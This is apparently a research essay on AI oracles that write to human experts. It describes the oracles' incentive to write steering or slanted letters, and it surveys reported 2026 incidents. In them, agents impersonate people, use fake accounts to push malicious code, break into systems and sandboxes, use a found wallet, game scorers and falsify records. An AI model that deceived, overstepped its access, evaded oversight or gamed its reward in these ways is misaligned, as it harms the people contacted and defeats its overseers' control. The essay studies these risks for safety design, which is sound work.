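In the diagram for an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Arrows also run from both the answer and the state of the world to the reward, because the reward measures whether the two match. The system can therefore raise its reward either by fitting its answer to the world or by giving an answer that leads people to make it true.

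The counterfactual design breaks the second route in one of two places, depending on whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. If they don't, the reward is real, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Everitt and colleagues note that the system therefore lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

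### Adding a letter before the answer

Neither design lets the oracle send anything before it answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave systems with more options to later research. The theorems by Everitt and colleagues cover a single decision, but an oracle that consults an expert has to decide both what to ask and what to answer. No published analysis of that case seems to exist, so what follows is an inference from these models, not a proven result.

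Sending a letter to an expert can increase the oracle's reward in two ways. First, the oracle can learn something from the expert's reply that makes its answer more accurate. Everitt and colleagues would call this an incentive for information, and it is the whole reason for consulting anyone. Second, what the expert does after reading the letter can change the world and make the outcome easier to predict. This creates an incentive for direct control. Hiding the oracle's answer does not remove that incentive, because the oracle has already sent the letter.

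Suppose the hospital asks whether the handbook will withdraw its warning within a year, and the oracle initially assigns this a 50 per cent chance. It could send no letter, or it could send a neutral one asking the editor whether a revision is planned. Suppose the reply to the neutral letter would leave it 80 per cent sure one way or the other. It could instead send a pointed letter that tells the editor a trial has contradicted the warning and pharmacists are confused, then asks when the correction will appear. Suppose this letter would make a withdrawal 95 per cent likely.

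| Letter | Oracle's confidence afterwards | Expected penalty on the real outcome | Value of the reply if the letter could not affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| Neutral | 80% either way | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Pointed | 95% for withdrawal | 0.0475 | About 0 |

An oracle rewarded for accuracy would score much higher with the pointed letter, even if the operator erases the answer. Withdrawing the warning might be good or bad for patients, but that does not affect the score. A letter that alarmed the editor into promising to keep the warning would score equally well.

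The operator could instead hold back the letter whenever the oracle's answer can earn a reward. The letter then can't influence the editor, but the editor can't reply either. Because the oracle is rewarded only for answers written without a reply, it can't learn from training which letters bring useful replies or how to use them. If a reply did arrive, the oracle could also infer that its current answer will earn nothing. The original design works because the oracle doesn't know whether its answer will be hidden, so it must write one answer for both cases. If it can tell the cases apart, it has no incentive to take care over an answer that people will read.

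A second program could play the editor on rewarded occasions. The system would then always get a reply, but it would learn to write letters that work on the program. In tests by Tang and colleagues, real people gave less informative replies than simulated people did, so a system trained on simulated editors might rely on more information than real editors would give.

In the low-bandwidth design, the operator could approve a list of permitted letters as well as permitted answers, but a safe letter and a safe answer might still be harmful in combination. The remedy for two oracles was to check and reward the first output before requesting the second. But a letter has no correct value to check, because its usefulness appears only in the answer that follows.

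None of this is a problem when the letter can't affect what the oracle is trying to find out. If the oracle asks the trial's author whether the participants took both drugs at the same hour, the letter's wording can't change when they took them. The hospital could therefore allow letters about settled facts more freely than letters about the future.

It also matters whether the oracle drafts its answer before or after contacting an expert. Rubi and Johannes distinguish an oracle that tries to be accurate given what it knows when it predicts from one that tries to make its prediction match the eventual outcome. The two behave identically if they have no chance to act between the prediction and the outcome, so ordinary training data can't distinguish them. An oracle that drafts an answer and then writes to an expert to verify it does have that chance, and an oracle of the second kind could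 use the letter to make the draft come true.

### Could a system learn to ask without steering?

One way to avoid this might be to train the system only on past exchanges. The hospital might have thousands of letters that its staff sent to specialists, along with the replies and records of what happened afterwards. Nothing the system does in training can change those events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for predictions in general. Training uses a fixed dataset, and events after the system's release can enter only a later, larger dataset, as ordinary observations.

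A fixed record of past letters prevents the system from influencing its own reward during training. But the record still shows which letters people followed up with accurate predictions, and those will include pointed letters that pushed an editor into a decision. If the developers reward the system for choosing letters like these, it will learn to steer people even though it steered no one in training. The record also contains only questions that somebody thought to ask.

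The rule may also be hard to keep in practice. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing between versions of a system based on how accurate they were after release, because this rewards a version that made its predictions come true. A hospital that renews its contract with whichever oracle was right most often last year would be making the same kind of choice.

A more promising solution is for the developers to score each letter by its value of information, calculated as though the letter could not affect the outcome, instead of rewarding the accuracy of the final answer. The last column of the table gives this score. The neutral letter would reduce the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, so it scores 0.09. The pointed letter scores roughly zero because the editor would promise a correction whatever the earlier plan had been, so the oracle would learn almost nothing from the reply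 about what would have happened without the letter.

An operator could apply a related check by comparing the oracle's present estimate with the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by their probability. If a letter only gathers information, the two must be equal, even though the replies may move the estimate up or down. With the neutral letter, the oracle's estimate starts at 50 per cent and has an even chance of ending at 80 or 20, which averages to 50. With the pointed letter, the oracle expects its estimate to move from 50 to 95 per cent. The difference of 45 points measures how far it expects to change the outcome.

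Both methods depend on the system's own estimates of how people will react, and this is their weakness. If the developers improve those estimates by rewarding accurate final answers, the incentive to steer can return. Scoring a letter in this way also doesn't stop it from influencing people; it only removes the reward for doing so. Even the neutral letter might remind the editor that the warning is out of date. If it does, an answer that ignores the effect will be wrong. Heitzig's objection to the counterfactual oracle therefore applies here too.

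### When the expert's approval is the reward

Instead of waiting a year for an outcome, a developer could ask the cardiologist to approve or reject each draft answer and reward the system for approvals. OpenAI's WebGPT similarly chose its answers by predicting which ones people would prefer, and a specialist's verdict seems like a better target than an ordinary reader's preference.

Suppose 70 per cent of the oracle's drafts are right, and the cardiologist approves 90 per cent of right drafts and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Of every 100 drafts, the cardiologist approves 66, of which 63 are right and 3 are wrong. Approved answers are therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for all drafts.

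Suppose the system learns to slant its letters. It might mention the trial first, leave the handbook's warning until the end, and ask whether the cardiologist "sees any problem" with the conclusion. If this raises the approval rate for wrong drafts from 10 to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, the cardiologist approves 63 right drafts and 15 wrong ones, so the pharmacist receives five times as many wrong answers with a specialist's approval. The overall approval rate rises from 66 to 78 per cent, while the share of approved answers that are right falls to 81 per cent.

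To reach 78 per cent honestly, the system would have to be right 85 per cent of the time, which means making half as many mistakes. Slanting its letters would earn the same reward and show the hospital the same record of approvals, and may well be easier to learn than getting better at cardiology.

If the system can also choose its experts, it may not need to slant anything to win approval. Suppose 70 per cent of its drafts are right, and a careless specialist approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. That specialist will approve 84.5 per cent of drafts overall. A system rewarded for approvals would tend to send its drafts to that specialist, even though only 79 per cent of the approved answers would be right.

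### Evidence that models can win people over

The drop in the cardiologist's accuracy was an assumption. Whether a model could cause it depends partly on how persuasive the model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on this from four preregistered experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6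 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information in the AI's messages. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. How persuasive a conversation was depended closely on how many checkable claims it contained, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

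It isn't clear how far this applies to cardiologists. The participants were volunteers in online surveys discussing public policy, and a specialist is much more likely to spot a mistake in a claim about a heart drug. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments show that it can persuade people, but not that it tends to. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a specialist's approval, which needs to last only until the answer reaches the pharmacist. The result for shorter messages is more encouraging, because an operator can limit the length of a letter.

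There is also some evidence that rewarding approval creates the tendency. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect reward of this sort with a reward for being correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training models on people's judgements of their output. Training on correctness raised human approval much less, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose much less. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. Their models are now old, but the comparison is useful because it changed the reward but kept the human check the same.

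Rewarding correctness also gave the models no incentive to explain themselves well on question-answering tasks, and their explanations often left people unsure. But on programming tasks, people became more confident and better calibrated. An oracle rewarded only for correct answers might therefore send a cardiologist drafts that are hard to check.

For the pharmacist's question, rewarding correctness still looks better than rewarding approval, if someone can eventually establish whether the answer was right. No letter can change whether the two drugs interact. But a letter could change what the handbook says, so rewarding correct forecasts about the handbook again gives the oracle a reason to send the pointed letter.

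### What if the oracle had nothing to gain?

An oracle has a motive to write slanted or pointed letters only if it chooses its words for their effects. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that ignores those effects "consequence-blind", meaning that it takes no account of any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

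They were more hopeful about weaker properties. An oracle might consider each prediction separately, without trying to influence later questions. They thought training might well produce this by default, although nobody could yet test for it reliably. An oracle might also learn to report its honest estimate instead of calculating which report would score best. Both approaches earn the same score on historical data, and honest reporting is simpler because it skips that calculation.

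The training method can also help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some methods lead to predictions that are accurate once announced, rather than to the exaggerated ones that score best. One such method repeatedly retrains the system on the outcomes that followed its previous prediction. In the bank example, a system that starts by announcing a 30 per cent chance of failure would drift down to 10, while one that starts at 70 would drift up to 90. Both end up accurate, but whether the bank is likely to fail then depends on where the training began.

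The most developed recent proposal is Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities from the fixed set of data described above. It may predict the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for those effects. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training rewards predictions based on their effects.

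Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group untrained Predictors by how closely they match the ideal answers, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, a Predictor checking its messages would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

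The independence assumption is only for illustration, and a single flaw could cause thousands of related errors. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't need independence. It does need C and R to be small, though, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. Their case that both are small is informal, and they leave experimental tests to future work. The bound is also less relevant to a harm that needs only one well-placed letter, because their argument covers only harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistake.

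Even an honest Predictor must sometimes choose among several answers, each of which would come true if it were given. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to ordinary computer code outside the Predictor, which follows explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. Suppose that the chance of a bank run would be 30 per cent if the newspaper printed nothing. Under his assumptions, the oracle would report a range from 10 to 30 per cent, where 10 per cent is the self-fulfilling value that repeated predictions would reach. A fixed rule determines both ends, so the oracle doesn't choose its answer, but an oracle that contacts experts must still choose whom to ask and how to word the letter.

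In the Scientist AI design, the code around the Predictor would also make that choice, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave the safety of such systems for later work. The Predictor could estimate how the handbook's editor would respond to each possible letter, with no stake in the result. But if the surrounding code then sent whichever letter was predicted to lead to the most accurate final answer, it would send the pointed one. For the whole system to be as disinterested as the Predictor, the rule for choosing letters would have to give no credit for changing the outcome, for example by scoring the reply as though the letter could not affect it.

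## What can go wrong when a system that seeks information can act?

A system that isn't rewarded for steering outcomes can still do harm while looking for an answer. Suppose the pharmacist's oracle needs to know the doses used in the trial. It could reveal too much about the patient in its letter to the author, or pose as a physician to get a faster reply. If no reply came, it could break into the trial's database, or pay a student at the author's university to look up the doses. Once it had a way to communicate with the university, it could also use that channel for other purposes.

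In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that AI agents had done such things to real people and organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

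None of the incidents described here came close to a catastrophe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces that danger to systems that have agency, superhuman abilities and goals that conflict with people's. One bad letter could lead to disaster only if something multiplied its effect. The system might reach many people, or something they all depend on. It might carry on after people refuse or try to stop it, or pursue an aim that its operator would reject. The routes to harm differ in how much they depend on these conditions.

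### Saying too much in the question

An expert needs some details of the case to judge a draft answer, and those details can identify people. A cardiologist in a small town might immediately recognize the patient from a letter about a 71-year-old on dialysis who takes both drugs, even if the letter doesn't include a name.

In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run passed details of its task to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent had to use biographical clues to find information about a person who had published a blog post. OpenAI had given the agent a stored copy of the web and meant to block its access to the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the restrictions and used it to reach the chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital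 of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from the task.

This resembles expert contact, except that the expert was a machine and nobody had permitted the consultation. The clues came from a public post, so the disclosure probably hurt no one. If a hospital's oracle disclosed a patient's record this way, it would be a serious breach. OpenAI said its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, so even a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee discretion, at least during training.

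A system can leak only what it can read, but some assistants can now read a great deal. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters review of internal posts at Meta. More than 24 of the posts reported that the company's assistant, Muse, had acted unprompted. Muse had reminded one employee to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed several of the reported actions to hallucination.

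OpenAI disclosed a different problem on 18 November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Neither company's system was consulting an expert, but an oracle that can read private messages and send mail has the access it needs to leak them.

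Some questions are dangerous whoever the patient is. If a system asks a virologist whether a particular change would help a virus to spread, everyone who reads the letter learns that the change may be worth trying. This route to catastrophe requires the least from the system, which doesn't have to be persistent or have bad goals. One letter could be enough if it contains dangerous information and reaches somebody willing to use it. Personal details cause large-scale harm only when many are disclosed, but they can build up quickly. An oracle that sends a hundred letters a day, with one unnecessary detail in each, gives away 36,500 details a year.

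### Lying to get a reply

A cardiologist who ignores a letter from software may well answer one from a colleague, so a system that needs the reply has an incentive to claim to be a colleague.

In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described an early example of a model deceiving a person to get help. In a test, the model needed a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, quotes the exchange. This was only one lie in one test, but the circumstances were ordinary. The model needed help from a person who might have refused if it had told the truth.

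By 2026, agents could keep up a pretence for much longer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to get through simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

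In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It had apparently picked the project because it mistakenly believed it was connected to the challenge. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or staff who approve changes, and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post about AISI's technical paper, reproduces a diagram of what followed. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, one of the agent's accounts denied it. A second account then claimed to have reviewed the code, and the first thanked it for the "independent verification". A human maintainer refused the code.

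The forged review is a particular worry for oracles because contacting experts is supposed to provide independent verification. An oracle that has to show the pharmacist a specialist's approval could fabricate one from a specialist who doesn't exist.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some runs had faulty prompts, which led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond its assigned scope to succeed. These prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

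An episode in October was closer to an oracle's work, because the agents were looking for answers and could ask people for them. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to retrieve the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist but supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. It kept telling them not to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, about 40 agents started to probe Epoch's real website on 20 October. Epoch noticed, gave them a way to write to its staff, and received 487 messages within three hours. Some used the names of real Epoch employees, and others came from supposed engineers or reviewers with an interest in the data.

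Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that agents impersonated Epoch staff and states that they reached no private data. Unlike AISI, Trajectory Labs left the model's built-in protections on. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

A system can do harm on a large scale with a few messages if it deceives the right person. A lie to a maintainer of widely used software could affect everyone who runs it, whereas a lie to one cardiologist wastes an hour and may lead to a wrong answer about one patient. But the system usually has to be persistent as well, because it has to keep up a false identity when people ask questions.

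### Taking what nobody will give

An oracle may discover that it has no right to see a fact it needs. Several of the 2026 incidents began roughly this way. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a June incident in which a model assigned to search for public information entered an organisation's internal system, made changes there and kept its access after somebody undid those changes. It also downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators what it had done.

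Another OpenAI model tried to get data on hospital beds from a government website, which blocked its request. It kept trying until it found a way around the controls, then took 24 years of records. At several points it wrote notes questioning whether this was ethical, but it carried on. In a milder case at Anthropic, a Claude agent working on an internal statistics project got past a paywall to obtain total voter counts for the state of Georgia. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* quotes a spokesperson as saying it did so "without being asked to". The stakes were low, since hospital bed numbers and voter totals are hardly secret, but that evidently didn't stop either system from breaking the rules to get them.

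The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, was much larger. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

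Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that would count as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the codes the agents already had would have passed.

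Seven hundred agents broke into a company to investigate a false belief. An oracle that misunderstood how its operator judged its answers could have a similar motive.

The investigators' conclusions deserve some caution. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the report states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI's own inquiry suggests that training contributed to the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

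Some agents did stop. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that judged that another was doing something malicious and declined to take part. Mint also mentions an unreleased Anthropic model that halted an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said firm conclusions would need more testing.

An intrusion could be catastrophic if a system altered or disabled something that lives depend on, such as the software that controls a hospital's drug supply. A system whose only goal is to read a record has no obvious reason to do that. But the search for public information in June ended in changes to somebody else's system, so a system may cause damage without aiming to. The danger grows when agents work together. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face agents reached milestones together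 that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

### Getting people to act

An oracle's questions can gradually turn into instructions. The oracle might ask a laboratory technician whether a patient's blood sample still exists, then ask for a test, then ask the technician to send some of the sample elsewhere. Each request could help answer the pharmacist's question, but by the end the technician is acting for the oracle.

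The worker in the GPT-4 test was in this position, on a small scale. In AISI's most serious case, the agent went further and sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One person who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

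A system that needs help can also pay for it. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something its task required, according to Financiarul. The model raised the question of permission in its notes, but reasoned that it had found the wallet's details in public, that somebody might steal the funds anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned them. It did not hire anyone, but marketplaces such as RentAHuman already let agents hire and pay workers.

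To do catastrophic harm through other people, a system would need many helpers, or one with access to something very dangerous. The helpers would also have to overlook what the work was for. Dividing a project into small jobs makes that easier, since a technician who tests one sample may notice nothing odd. But people are slow and curious, and some of them would report what they saw. The system would have to keep to its plan through weeks of delay and refusal, working toward a goal its operator didn't want. An oracle that is only trying to find out about two drugs has no reason to do this.

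### Using the line for something else

The September agent opened a channel to an outside chatbot to answer a question, but soon used it to look for more access as well. Four of its 18 questions to the chatbot contained no clues about the blogger and instead asked how to search the web, fetch websites or get a wider connection.

Financiarul describes another OpenAI agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web and used outside services to get around the ban. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over, when the method could no longer help answer the question.

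A channel can also connect agents to one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task apparently involved looking things up on the web, where they could read pages but were not supposed to write. They found a way to write using their read access. On the wiki, they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways to get around their restrictions.

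This makes it harder to rely on the boundary between reading the web and contacting people, as the WebGPT team partly did in 2021. That was reasonable for a weak model, but a more capable one that is only allowed to read may discover that it can leave a message by sending a query.

The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. AISI found that one agent had left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents discovered and used them. Oracles that read a shared archive of experts' replies could pass messages to one another in a similar way.

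Communication between copies of an oracle becomes dangerous if they share ways to deceive the people who check their work, but not if they only share what they have learned about a drug. This danger therefore depends heavily on the copies' goals conflicting with the operator's. Agents in the Hugging Face case researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found some successful falsification, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Shared messages can also let a plan outlast the agent that began it.

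### The ordinary cost to experts

Most of the harm from expert contact may come from a more mundane problem, the volume of messages. An oracle can write a letter in seconds, but a specialist may need up to an hour to answer it. During the three hours in October when agents could write to Epoch's staff, a message arrived every 22 seconds on average. No organisation could give each message careful attention at that rate, even if all of them had been honest.

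Mistaken messages can take up just as much time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Mint, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. In another test, an unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, it submitted the real form on the real website. Such mistakes create work for officials, who can't safely assume that a tip about a killing is false.

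Experts who refuse an agent's request may face further trouble. AI Frontier's newsletter *Rogue Agents, Gemini Deep Think, and Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that an agent offered code to matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts, and, after a maintainer rejected the code, published a blog post shaming the maintainer. The account is brief, and it's unclear from it how much a person directed the agent. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's assistants tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts. One assistant's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial interest in such reports, but a cardiologist who asks an oracle to stop writing to them still needs some assurance that it will.

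Even polite and accurate letters could overwhelm people. Suppose 50 hospitals each have an oracle that sends a hundred letters a day, and 1 per cent of these letters go to the researcher who ran one important trial. The researcher would receive 50 letters a day and, at ten minutes each, need more than eight hours to reply. Each hospital could correctly calculate that its own letters were worth sending, because the calculation would include any fee the researcher charges but not the time taken up by the other 49 hospitals' letters.

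The author would probably respond by skimming the letters or ignoring them. Skimmed letters get worse answers, which makes asking less useful for everybody, including patients whose cases really need a specialist. And if experts begin to ignore anything a machine has written, systems will have more to gain by pretending to be human.

### Do these cases tell us much about oracles?

A sceptic can fairly object that the most dramatic incidents involved agents told to hack. Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and disabled filters. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had explicitly told those agents how they could and could not use the internet. A system that answers a pharmacist's questions would have a different task, and its operator could give it far fewer tools.

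Harmless behaviour was also much more common, even in these tests. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents on ExploitGym, which means at least 20,000, so at most 6 per cent of them communicated with one another. Most requests to people are harmless, but a count of incidents can't show how rare the exceptions are, because it leaves out ordinary requests such as Google's system asking a shop for its opening hours.

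Such a count can also be too low. OpenAI took until August or September to discover three of the four June cases that Financiarul describes. Its list of 19 incidents, the latest from October, may well omit others that nobody has noticed.

The objection about hacking is weaker when one looks at what the agents had to do.

| Case in 2026 | Task | Did the task involve hacking? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
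| German wiki, June | Look things up on the web | No | Reading allowed, writing not |
| Non-public tables, June | Search for public information | No | A test by OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, July | Exploit weaknesses in test software | Yes | Agents supposedly isolated; many tasks impossible by accident |
| AISI, July | Get through a simulated network | Yes | Open internet; filters off; some prompts faulty |
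| Outside chatbot, September | Find information about a blogger | No | Training run; live internet supposedly blocked |
| Voter counts, October | Work on a statistics project | No | Internal research at Anthropic |
| Epoch AI, October | Retrieve answers to problems that didn't exist | Not explicitly | Impossible by design; orders never to give up; protections on |

Most of these tasks were requests for information, so giving a system the purpose of answering questions evidently doesn't limit the means it will use. The systems were still agents that could run code over many steps, and a strict oracle with no tools could have done none of this. But an oracle at the second of the six steps, which reads documents to improve its answers, has much the same task as the agents on the German wiki.

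The cases provide much less evidence that these systems had ambitions of their own. AISI attributed the deception in its tests to pursuit of the assigned task, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score. The conflict was over which methods they could use to succeed. Such a conflict can be about something as ordinary as where to post results. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, while the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's rules. An oracle that reads experts' letters will also come across instructions that its operator didn't write.

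Some researchers still regard the incidents as serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the events of 2026 a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The record is mixed by that standard. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI's September run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

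It is unclear whether permission to consult experts would make such behaviour more or less likely. An oracle that can ask the trial's author for the doses has less reason to break into the database. OpenAI found that agents learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, which suggests that a working, legitimate channel might help. The agents that wrote to Epoch had such a channel and lied anyway, but the answers they wanted didn't exist, so an honest request would have failed too.

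Many of the Hugging Face agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that wrote to Epoch had tasks designed to be impossible. In some of AISI's runs, the agent only believed that it could not succeed within the rules. The pharmacist's question may really be impossible to answer if the trial never recorded the doses and its author has died. An oracle can always reply that nobody knows, but it will only do so if its operator has made that answer acceptable.

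## What limits could make expert contact safer, and what would they cost?

An operator who accepts "nobody knows" as an answer removes one reason for an oracle to break rules. The operator can also restrict who sends the oracle's letters, who receives them, what they contain and how many go out. No experiment seems to have compared these limits, so we have to judge them by arithmetic and evidence from related tasks.

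| Limit | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose which questions to send | Letters nobody has approved | Careless approval | Staff time on every letter |
| The operator appoints a fixed panel of experts | Contact with strangers | Favouring the most lenient member | Facts that only an outsider knows |
| Questions follow fixed templates | Leaked details and hidden messages | A harmful choice among permitted questions | Questions nobody foresaw |
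| One expert supplies facts and another grades the answer | Rewards for winning over the source | Answers that mislead the grader | A second expert for each graded case |
| The system identifies itself, keeps records and may contact only so many people | Impersonation and floods of letters | Harmful content in an honest letter | Probably fewer replies |

### Questions for people to send

In the most cautious arrangement, the oracle can't send messages itself. It displays a question for the trial's author, and the pharmacist decides whether to send it. This prevents the oracle from contacting anyone secretly, and a pharmacist who signs the letter has a reason to read it first.

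The oracle must still work out which questions are worth showing. The Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a predictor with no stake in its effects, could do this too. Its world model generates cause-and-effect theories that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to shorter ones, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. If two explanations fit equally well and only one implies that a drug is dangerous, the estimated probability of harm still takes that explanation into account.

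The system's only action is to output probabilities, but it can still help to plan research. It proposes experiments that should distinguish between its theories, people carry them out, and the results go into the next round of data. The usefulness of an experiment or question q is its expected information gain:

gain(q) = H(T) − Σ P(y) H(T | y).

Here H(T) is the system's uncertainty about which theory T is right, measured in bits, and the sum covers every possible result y. Suppose the handbook's warning reflects either a danger at high doses or a danger to patients with kidney disease, and the two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the author's reply about doses would point to the right theory 90 per cent of the time, the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.47 bits, and the expected gain from asking is 0.53 bits. If a reply to another question would be right only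 60 per cent of the time, the expected gain is 0.03 bits, and that question ranks lower on the list.

Calculating the information gain of every possible experiment would take too long, so the plan is to train two further networks on imaginary cases. For each case, the system makes up an experiment, draws a theory from its current beliefs, and draws a result that the theory would predict. One network learns from these cases to estimate information gain, and the other learns to propose more informative experiments more often.

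A question with high information gain may not improve a decision. Learning which organ removes the drug from the body might provide a full bit of information without changing what the pharmacist should do. A hospital would therefore do better to rank questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answers are expected to improve its decisions, but somebody would then have to specify how bad each possible mistake would be. The hospital could put those judgements in ordinary code outside the predictor, where people can inspect them.

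### How agency could return

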